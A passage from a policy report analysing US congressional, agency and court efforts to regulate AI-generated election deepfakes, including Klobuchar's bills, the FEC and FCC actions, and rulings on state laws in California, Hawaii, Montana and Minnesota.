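Timing also matters for counterspeech, the principle that the remedy for false speech is more speech. If a fake appears a year before an election, there is plenty of time to expose it, so a ban is hard to defend as the least restrictive option. This argument against a ban is weaker for a last-minute fake like the Biden robocalls. But Czerniawski and Blackburn (2024) write in *Testimony*, their letter for Americans for Prosperity, that even then people had worked out by the next day that AI had probably generated the voice. A ban that covered only the final days of a campaign would be easier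 to justify.

Mitch McConnell, then Senate Republican leader, raised related objections in *McConnell Opening Remarks At Rules Committee Markup On A.I. In Political Speech* (2024). He argued that senators shown a dozen political ads would disagree about which were intentionally misleading, and that regulating unpaid speech would be a first in 50 years of modern campaign finance law. Czerniawski and Blackburn worried that the "reasonable person" test could catch a fundraising email with the candidate's wrinkles removed. That seems unlikely, since smoother skin would not normally give viewers a fundamentally different impression. But even a losing lawsuit could make an opponent pay for lawyers in the last weeks before an election.

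### How supporters defended the ban

Potter argued that voters have a First Amendment interest in assessing political messages, while nobody has a right to "intentionally defraud or deceive voters". Before the committee vote, Campaign Legal Center (2024), which Potter founded and leads, applied this argument to the ban bill, calling it "narrowly tailored to prohibit only the most pernicious uses of AI".

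This defense fits a narrower bill better than the one before the committee. *Alvarez* protected even deliberate lies, and fraud requires that someone relied on the lie and was harmed as a result. The ban bill does not require reliance or harm, and it does not explicitly require an intent to deceive. Campaign Legal Center, like Public Citizen, made the bill sound narrower than it is by describing it as a ban on deceptive "political ads".

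Protect Democracy (2024), another nonprofit that supported all three bills, was more cautious. It noted that the Supreme Court has recognized a compelling interest in preventing voter confusion and has spoken approvingly of laws against impersonating government officials. Impersonation is a useful analogy for a cloned voice that tells people not to vote, but less so for a fake video of a candidate falling asleep at a funeral, which the ban bill could also cover. Protect Democracy urged the committee to "continue to tailor this bill" so that it targeted the most harmful fraud.

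Public Citizen does not appear to have published a comparable constitutional defense of the ban bill. The closest it came was Holman's testimony in Maine, which defended only a disclosure rule.

### The case for and against labels

Klobuchar and Protect Democracy both defended labels by pointing to Supreme Court rulings that upheld disclosure rules. In the best known of these rulings, *Citizens United v. FEC* (2010), the Court struck down limits on corporate election spending but upheld a requirement that political ads identify their sponsors.

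McConnell replied that disclaimers have always been used to tell voters who is paying for or endorsing an ad, never to regulate its content. Czerniawski and Blackburn made a similar legal argument, that the Court has recognized only two interests that can justify mandatory disclaimers: preventing corruption and informing voters about who is trying to influence their lawmakers. An AI label informs voters about something else. Knowing that a candidate never said the words in an ad seems at least as useful as knowing which committee bought it, but a court would have to extend the existing rulings to uphold a label on that ground.

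The length of a label is a more practical problem. Czerniawski and Blackburn noted that some ads last only 10 seconds. The disclaimer bill's model spoken notice, at its four-second minimum, would take up 40% of such an ad and about 13% of a 30-second ad, not counting the usual statement of who paid. But the bill allows other forms of label, so the FEC might accept a shorter notice.

The software industry mostly agreed with Klobuchar on labels but with her critics on the ban. SIIA (2024), a trade association with nearly 400 members, supported the disclaimer and guidance bills, but warned that the ban could help politicians "target accurate content they simply don't like". It was also concerned about platforms' liability, an obvious interest of its members. Its claim that existing law already addressed the harm was too optimistic, because the rule against fraudulent misrepresentation has gaps.

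### State laws in court

Kohls, who made the Harris video, sued California minutes after Governor Gavin Newsom signed two deepfake laws on September 17, 2024, according to *Kohls v. Bonta*, a case page by his lawyers at the Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute. One law, AB 2839, restricted deceptive election content and let almost anyone who received it sue. The other, AB 2655, required large platforms to remove or label such content. Judge John Mendez blocked AB 2839 that October and struck it down in August 2025.

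In *Kohls v. Bonta* (2025), the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California rejected one of the main arguments against laws restricting political deepfakes. Judge Mendez found that political deepfakes do threaten elections, citing the Biden robocalls, and that California had a compelling interest in regulating them. He ruled against California's law because the state had not shown that milder measures would be inadequate. California's expert testified that political deepfakes are "sticky" and spread too fast for governments to counteract. The plaintiffs' expert pointed to Community Notes, the corrections that users add to posts on X, as an alternative. Mendez also listed defamation suits, privacy suits and public education.

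Several other defects were specific to California's law. It punished fakes likely to harm a candidate but not fakes likely to help one, which Mendez considered viewpoint discrimination. The phrase "electoral prospects" was too vague, because a fake speech calling for open borders might please some voters and repel others. The state's lawyer would not take a position on whether the law covered the Harris video. The law allowed parody only with a label so large that it could fill the screen, which "would kill the joke". The injunction protects only the named plaintiffs.

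Mendez struck down AB 2655 on a different ground, Section 230, a federal law that generally shields platforms from liability for what users post. California appealed. In Alliance Defending Freedom's *Answering Brief of Appellees* (2026), filed in March, the plaintiffs asked the Ninth Circuit to affirm on Section 230 and also argued that AB 2655 violates the First Amendment. The *Brief of Amici Curiae Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression and TechFreedom* (2026) supported them. The plaintiffs' brief is the latest filing on the Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute's page.

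Hawaii's law was narrower in some respects. According to the U.S. District Court for the District of Hawaii's decision in *The Babylon Bee, LLC v. Lopez* (2026), it applied only to advertisements, only from February of an election year, and only to people who distributed them recklessly. It also exempted any fake with a sufficiently prominent disclaimer. Despite these limits and the exemption, Judge Shanlyn Park struck the law down in January 2026, finding that it discriminated by content and speaker, The Washington Times (2026) reported.

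In September 2026, a federal judge also ruled against Montana, finding that its law requiring disclaimers on negative political ads with AI-generated content was likely unconstitutional, according to MediaPost's *Montana Deepfake Law Likely Unconstitutional, Judge Rules* (2026). Manney (2026) noted in *Montana Wanted to Stop AI Lies*, a commentary on a conservative site, that the concern was again viewpoint discrimination. Lutey (2026) reported in *Federal court blocks Montana's AI campaign ad law* that the order covers one former legislator and a political committee.

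Courts have so far left Minnesota's deepfake law in force without finding it constitutional. The law makes it a crime to share a deepfake within 90 days before an election if, among other conditions, the person knows or reasonably should know that it is fake. Bloomberg Law's *Minnesota Political Deepfake Ban to Stay in Place During Lawsuit* (2026) reports that the Eighth Circuit refused in February to block the law because Mary Franson, a Republican state legislator, had waited 16 months to ask. The other plaintiff, Kohls, lacked standing (a sufficient personal stake to sue), according to Moreno (2026), *8th Circ. Lets Stand Minn. Law Banning Election Deepfakes*. Franson and Kohls asked the full court to rehear the case in March, the latest step listed in Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute's *Kohls v. Ellison*. Standing was also a problem for X's separate challenge in December 2025, according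 to Weld (2025), *Judge Rejects X's Early Attempt To Block Minn. Deepfake Law*.

### Applying the rulings to the federal bills

The rulings against California, Hawaii and Montana come from trial courts, so they do not bind judges elsewhere. But if other judges followed Mendez, they would probably strike down the ban. It restricts speech by content and requires no proof of harm, and the government would have to explain why counterspeech and lawsuits under existing law are not enough. The ban is also broader than the state laws in some ways, since it applies all year and has no exception for labelled fakes. Opponents could also cite Klobuchar's disclaimer bill as a less restrictive alternative.

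The federal ban bill would avoid some of the problems with California's law. It exempts parody without demanding a label, lets only candidates sue, and does not require anyone to predict a fake's effect on "electoral prospects". The Section 230 ruling might matter if a candidate sued a platform, but it would not make a federal law unconstitutional. The bill also covers both flattering and hostile fakes, which helps it avoid the charge of viewpoint discrimination. Public Citizen's definition of a political deepfake includes an aim to damage the candidate's reputation. Adding that requirement would narrow the bill and protect more harmless speech, but it would also repeat the one-sidedness that Mendez criticized in California's law.

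The news exceptions have a similar drawback. Supporters can cite them as evidence of careful drafting, but Mendez considered California's special treatment of broadcasters and websites to be discrimination between speakers. Czerniawski and Blackburn had already complained that the federal bill favored established media over independent journalists and bloggers.

Mendez suggested that a law might survive if it covered only false speech that caused a recognized legal harm, or demonstrable lies about when, where or how to vote. The FAIR Elections Act, which Public Citizen also endorsed, is closer to the second kind of law than the ban bill is. But in August 2026 the Eighth Circuit exempted a conservative group from Minnesota's separate law on election misinformation, according to Raw Story's *Right-wing group exempted from voting lie ban by court* (2026). A law about voting lies would therefore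 also be open to challenge.

The disclaimer bill has better prospects. Unlike Montana's law, it applies to both favorable and unfavorable ads, and it does not single out parody for labels, as California's did. Its biggest obstacle is Mendez's view that compelled disclosure outside commercial advertising must pass strict scrutiny. He refused to apply the more lenient test for campaign finance disclosures, partly because the plaintiffs were making creative work. A sponsor of ordinary campaign ads would have a weaker argument for strict scrutiny. A separate California law, which requires candidates and political committees to disclose AI in their ads, remained in force after the 2024 injunction, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Judge blocks California law that targeted deepfake campaign ads* (2024). But Kohls had not challenged that law, so the court did not rule in its favor by leaving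 it in force.

The disclaimer bill is most vulnerable because it also covers AI material that misleads nobody, and a judge might see little reason to require a label on that material. Paid satire is a harder case, because Klobuchar wanted labels to help with parody, while Mendez thought a mandatory label could ruin it. A court could uphold the rule for most paid ads but refuse to enforce it against someone who paid to run the Harris video.

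## Why the bills stalled in Congress

The disclaimer bill fared no better in the Senate than the ban bill, although it is easier to defend in court. The Rules Committee approved the two by identical votes in May 2024, and eleven weeks later one senator blocked both within minutes of each other.

### The committee vote

On May 15, 2024, the committee voted 9–2 along party lines for the ban bill and the disclaimer bill, and 11–0 for the guidance bill, according to Roll Call's *Senate Rules advances three AI election bills* (2024). The 9–2 count understates the opposition because some absent Republicans voted no by proxy, and the official result leaves proxies out (Roth, *With GOP opposed, U.S. Senate panel advances bills to combat AI*, 2024). Democracy Docket's *Senate Committee Advances Bills Ensuring AI Does Not Impact Security of 2024* names two of them, McConnell and Ted Cruz of Texas.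 Neither account names the two Republicans who voted no in person, but Fischer was almost certainly one, since she argued against both bills at the meeting.

Fischer called the bills "over-inclusive" and, according to Feiner in The Verge, shared McConnell's objection to restricting unpaid political speech. CyberScoop's *Three bills governing AI in elections pass Senate committee* reports that Fischer also complained that the phrase "materially deceptive" would leave people unsure what they could publish. This criticism was fair because the bill never defines "materially".

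She also argued that the states should handle the problem. According to Democracy Docket, she thought campaigns could already use state law to get fraudulent or defamatory ads removed, perhaps faster than under the bills. This seems optimistic, because although a lawyer's letter may persuade a television station to drop an ad, American courts rarely stop allegedly defamatory speech before a trial.

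Klobuchar replied that "we do not preempt the state laws", which may have been too simple. Both bills would amend the Federal Election Campaign Act, which has long had a clause that supersedes state law on federal elections. Courts have often read the clause narrowly, so state deepfake laws might well have survived, but a defendant could have argued that the clause preempted them.

Klobuchar also told the committee that the bills had "significant bipartisan support outside of this committee". This was true, but they had little bipartisan support among the committee's own members. The ban bill's Republican cosponsors were Hawley, Collins and Pete Ricketts, Fischer's fellow senator from Nebraska. Murkowski cosponsored the disclaimer bill. None of the four sat on the Rules Committee.

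### The objections of July 31

On July 31, Schumer, then the majority leader, urged the Senate to pass the ban bill and the disclaimer bill "without delay", with fewer than 100 days left before the election (Congressional Record, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2024). Klobuchar then asked for unanimous consent to pass the ban bill, and Fischer objected.

Fischer had three main objections, according to the Congressional Record: the bill was too broad, its vague terms would discourage protected speech, and it recycled parts of the "partisan For the People Act". She said it would ban political ads with AI-generated audio or visuals, even from "commonly used image and video editing programs". That overstates the ban, which applies only if the result would mislead a reasonable person. Her comparison with the For the People Act had more basis, because that large Democratic election bill included deepfake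 provisions. The House passed it in the previous Congress, but it never became law, according to the Congressional Research Service.

Klobuchar next asked for consent on the disclaimer bill. Fischer objected again because it resembled the Honest Ads Act and the DISCLOSE Act, two older proposals for more disclosure in political advertising. She called both partisan, although Klobuchar had introduced the Honest Ads Act in 2017 with a Republican, John McCain.

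Fischer's second objection, to new federal burdens on political speech, had little to do with AI. Klobuchar had pointed out that the disclaimer bill exempted minor edits, a change she made after criticism at a committee hearing, but a better definition of AI could not resolve Fischer's objection. Fischer said she would welcome "a thoughtful policy proposal" on deepfakes but did not offer one.

Klobuchar hoped that the two of them could "work something out" in the fall, at least on disclaimers. She spoke in favor of the bills again on September 24, but no agreement followed. It is unclear whether she made another formal request that year. The U.S. Senate history of the ban bill lists nothing after May 15, 2024, when the bill went onto the calendar of measures ready for floor action, but it also omits the failed request of July 31, so it may omit later requests too.

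The guidance bill went onto the calendar the same day, and the U.S. Senate took no further action on it either. Klobuchar did not include it in her July 31 requests, even though Fischer had supported it in committee. All three bills expired when that Congress ended in January 2025.

### Why no recorded vote followed

Fischer's objections explain why the bills didn't pass on July 31, but not why they failed over the whole year. A single senator can block a request for unanimous consent, but Schumer, who supported the bills, could still have scheduled an ordinary vote as majority leader.

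An ordinary vote would probably have required 60 senators to overcome a filibuster, as The Hill's *Election-related AI bills test bipartisan support for regulation* (2024) noted. Democrats and their allies held 51 seats. If all of them had supported the ban bill, its three Republican cosponsors would have brought the total to 54, and Murkowski might have made it 55. The disclaimer bill had only one Republican cosponsor, so it started further from 60, though some senators who opposed a ban might have accepted a disclaimer.

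Overcoming a filibuster can also take days of floor time, which was scarce before the election. Klobuchar made her requests on a day when the Senate was working through nominations. But there is no direct evidence that Schumer wanted a recorded vote and could not find time for one. More likely, he saw little point in spending days on a vote he expected to lose, even though a defeat would have put Republicans on record.

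The bills were short of votes, probably because opposition from Republican leaders made it harder for other Republicans to support them. McConnell, who led the party in the Senate, spoke against both bills at the markup and voted no by proxy. According to The Hill, he argued that the bills could "tamper" with a "well-developed legal regime" for taking down false ads. Fischer, who also opposed them, was the party's senior member on the committee responsible for election law. Some Republican senators, such as Hawley and Collins, were willing to disagree with their leaders.

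Republicans were willing to support some AI legislation. In the Congressional Record's *Unanimous Consent Request* (2024), Klobuchar mentioned that the Commerce Committee had approved other AI bills that same day with support from both parties. The bills on AI in elections stalled because they involved election law, which the parties had fought over for years.

This explanation does not fit the guidance bill, which no Republican on the committee voted against but which still did not become law. Mintz predicted in June 2024 that Congress could agree on reports and non-binding guidelines, but that stronger AI rules were unlikely to pass. The prediction was too optimistic about the guidelines. The bill most likely stalled because it was a low priority. Its advice was voluntary, so it had few opponents but also gave legislators little reason to spend time on it.

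The civil liberties groups' letter had less visible effect, and there is no good evidence that it changed a vote. The ACLU, FIRE and the other signatories opposed only the ban bill, yet the disclaimer bill received the same vote. Every Democrat whose vote counted supported the ban, even though the ACLU and the Electronic Frontier Foundation might have been expected to sway Democrats more than Republicans. Fischer used some of the same arguments, so the letter may have strengthened her case, but she and McConnell had their own reasons to oppose the bills.

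The House had versions of all three bills, but none of the three became law. Derek Kilmer, a Washington Democrat, and Tony Gonzales, a Texas Republican, led the ban bill in the House. Brian Fitzpatrick, a Pennsylvania Republican, and Chrissy Houlahan, a Pennsylvania Democrat, introduced the guidance bill two days before the Senate markup. Joseph Morelle, a New York Democrat, introduced the House version of the AI Transparency in Elections Act of 2024 in June, but it did not advance beyond the Committee on House Administration.

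House inaction may have discouraged senators from trying harder to pass their own bills, though it cannot directly explain why the Senate did not pass them. Republicans controlled the House, and Roth notes that Speaker Mike Johnson had often led opposition to the Biden administration's efforts against political disinformation. A Senate leader had reason to doubt that Johnson would schedule a vote on a deepfake ban in the last weeks of a presidential campaign.

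### The deepfake law that Congress did pass

In 2025, Congress passed the Take It Down Act, which makes it a crime to knowingly publish intimate images of people without their consent, including AI-made fakes. Platforms must remove such images within 48 hours of a valid request. The Senate passed the bill by unanimous consent, the House passed it 409 to 2, and President Trump signed it in May. First lady Melania Trump, who had campaigned for the bill, added her signature, as a photograph in Tech Times' *NO FAKES Act Heads to Senate Vote June 18* (2026) shows.

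Cruz was the new law's lead sponsor, and Klobuchar was its lead Democrat. They had been on opposite sides of the ban bill a year earlier. The new law was stricter than the ban bill in some ways. It included prison sentences and a deadline for platforms, neither of which Klobuchar had proposed for election fakes. The Electronic Frontier Foundation opposed it too, warning that platforms would remove lawful speech.

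It is hard to blame the procedure alone, because any senator could have blocked the Take It Down Act and none did. Fake sexual images harm identifiable people, many of them girls, and contribute almost nothing to public debate. A fake of a candidate may be a lie, a joke or a fair criticism, and the politicians voting on the law may benefit or suffer from such fakes. The Take It Down Act also had the support of a Republican White House, but it is difficult to tell how much that mattered, because the Senate had already passed an earlier version in December 2024, before Trump took office.

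The NO FAKES Act is more relevant to election deepfakes. It would give everyone a property right in their voice and appearance, with exemptions for parody, news and documentaries. A candidate might use such a law against some campaign fakes, depending on how courts read the exemptions. Roll Call's *AI deepfakes bill advanced by Senate Judiciary Committee* (2026) reports that the committee approved the bill by voice vote on June 18, 2026. It had seven Democratic and eight Republican cosponsors. Cruz and three other senators still raised free-speech concerns about it.

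### The attempt to use federal agencies

Public Citizen had tried to avoid depending on Congress by asking the FEC on May 16, 2023, to declare that the existing ban on fraudulent misrepresentation covered deceptive AI ads. The commissioners split 3–3 on June 22 over whether to invite public comments. According to the office of Senator Ben Ray Luján (*Luján, Schiff, Klobuchar Lead Bicameral Letter Urging FEC to Reconsider AI Decision*), Klobuchar and other members of Congress asked the agency to reconsider in a letter that Public Citizen endorsed. Public Citizen filed a second petition on July 13. The FEC agreed in August to take comments, and it received more than 2,000.

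The legal dispute was over the word "for" in a law that bars a candidate from falsely claiming to speak or act "for" another candidate in a damaging way. In Public Citizen's *FEC's Spineless 'Compromise' Proposal Leaves U.S. Elections Vulnerable*, Weissman argued that somebody who fakes an opponent's speech is speaking "for" that opponent. The law can be read this way, but its wording fits a forged press release better than an attack ad. If a campaign fakes its opponent's voice in an ad but states that it paid for the ad, it is not obviously pretending to be the opponent's campaign.

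On September 19, 2024, the FEC voted 3–1, with two abstentions, against writing a new rule on AI, according to Torchinsky and Roberts's *FEC Issues No New Rulemaking in the use of AI* (2024). It then voted 5–1 for an interpretive rule, a form of guidance that does not have the force of law. The FEC's *Commission approves Notification of Disposition, Interpretive Rule on artificial intelligence in campaign* (2024) says that the misrepresentation law is "technology neutral" and that the agency will apply it case by case.

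Two commissioners who supported the guidance, Dara Lindenbaum and Shana Broussard, called it "an important and bipartisan step". Weissman had already dismissed the draft as answering "a question that was never in doubt". He was largely right, since few people thought that using AI made a fraud legal. People disagreed about whether a deepfake attack ad counts as this kind of fraud, and the FEC left that for a future case.

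Public Citizen promised to bring such cases when suitable examples appeared. But the FEC needs four commissioners to decide one, and it lost that quorum in spring 2025. Even the rule Public Citizen wanted would have been narrow. According to The Regulatory Review, the rule's supporters accepted that the provision covers candidates and their agents, not independent political committees. Public Citizen still considered the rule worthwhile because candidates were sharing fakes, as the DeSantis campaign had done.

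In July 2024 the FCC proposed that radio and television broadcasters ask political advertisers whether their ads contained AI-generated content. Stations would have to disclose any such content on air and in their public files. The commissioners approved the proposal 3–2 on party lines, according to the law firm Pillsbury. Weissman welcomed it in Public Citizen's *New FCC AI Disclosure Rule Is a Desperately Needed Safeguard for Elections*. The proposal would not have covered ordinary social media posts, so neither the DeSantis video nor Musk's post would have needed a label.

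Republicans objected to the FCC's role as well as to the rule. Sean Cooksey, the FEC's Republican chair, warned that the proposal intruded on his agency's jurisdiction, though his Democratic vice chair, Ellen Weintraub, wrote that the FCC could contribute useful expertise. Bradley Smith, a former FEC chair, argued in Communications Daily (2024) that, by the same logic, the Federal Reserve could regulate political ads because people buy them with money. The analogy is a little unfair, since the FCC already requires broadcasters to identify the sponsors of political ads, but it was unclear whether that power extended to AI labels.

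In *Statement of Commissioner Brendan Carr, Dissenting* (Carr, 2024), Brendan Carr, the FCC's senior Republican, accused the agency of echoing an initiative by the Democratic National Committee. By October he was saying that Congress should decide whether to regulate political speech, and he correctly predicted that no rule would arrive before the election. Carr became FCC chairman in January 2025, which left the FCC's proposal with little chance.

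Supporters of regulation therefore faced obstacles both at the agencies and in Congress. The Congressional Research Service concluded from the FEC's discussion that most commissioners thought they lacked the authority to write broader rules without a new law, and Carr made a similar argument about the FCC. But Fischer had just blocked two bills in the Senate that would have provided one.

### New bills and the fight over state laws

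When Klobuchar reintroduced the ban bill as S. 1213 on March 31, 2025, she could no longer schedule its markup herself, as she could a year earlier. Republicans had won the Senate, and McConnell, one of the bill's leading opponents, now chaired the Rules Committee and controlled that decision. The bill went to his committee the day she reintroduced it, and the U.S. Senate history lists no later action as of April 2026.

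Klobuchar reintroduced the guidance bill as S. 2346 in July 2025 with Collins and Mark Kelly, an Arizona Democrat. The committee vote on the bill in 2024 was unanimous, according to Capitol Releases' *Klobuchar, Collins & Kelly Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Provide AI Guidelines*. S. 2346 went to the same committee.

Democrats introduced two more bills in late July 2026, about three months before the midterms. Morelle and four others introduced H.R. 9922, U.S. Congress' *AI Transparency in Elections Act of 2026* (2026), which went to the Committee on House Administration like its predecessor. Schiff and Khanna reintroduced the AI Ads Act, and IANS's *US lawmakers move to ban deceptive AI ads* (2026) lists Public Citizen among the bill's supporters. The AI Ads Act would extend the misrepresentation rule beyond candidates and their agents, which would address part of the problem that had frustrated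 the group at the FEC. But Republicans controlled Congress, and neither bill had a Republican sponsor when it was introduced.

Meanwhile, states kept passing their own laws. Klobuchar counted 18 states with laws in July 2024, and by June 2026 Public Citizen's tracker showed 31 in force. She saw these laws as evidence that both parties wanted federal action, while Fischer saw them as a reason for Congress to stay out. Both readings are reasonable, but only the federal action Klobuchar wanted would cover races for Congress and the presidency in states that have no law.

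Fischer's argument relied on the federal government leaving the states alone, but President Trump warned them in December 2025 not to regulate AI. Six months later they were increasingly doing so anyway, according to ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026). In June 2026, *White House offers to trade state AI preemption for federal online safety* (Stan, 2026) reported that the administration was offering to support online safety measures, including the NO FAKES Act, if Congress passed a law blocking state AI rules. The Senate had voted 99–1 in July 2025, with Fischer in the majority, to remove a broad moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill.

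Federal limits on state AI laws could block state election deepfake laws, depending on how the limits are worded. A June 2026 House draft would bar states for three years from enforcing laws "targeting the development of AI models", according to Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*. A state law against distributing a deepfake of a candidate would probably survive, because it regulates how people use AI rather than how companies build it. A broader ban on state AI rules might block it.

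This left Public Citizen defending state laws while it was still asking Congress for a federal one. Klobuchar's bills cover only federal elections, so they could not have replaced the state laws. The Mercury News' *AI-generated content is flooding political campaigns* (2026) describes an ad in California's race for governor that showed Gavin Newsom operating a robotic party machine. No reasonable person would think the scene was real, but even a convincing fake in that race would fall outside the federal bills.

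Congress had not passed a new law on election deepfakes by the midterms of November 3, 2026, and there is no sign that it acted on any of the pending bills in the following month. The argument over state laws continued, and on November 29, Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reported that the Electronic Privacy Information Center had contested every federal attempt at preemption since the previous December. S. 1213, H.R. 9922 and the AI Ads Act will expire in early January 2027 unless Congress passes them first.
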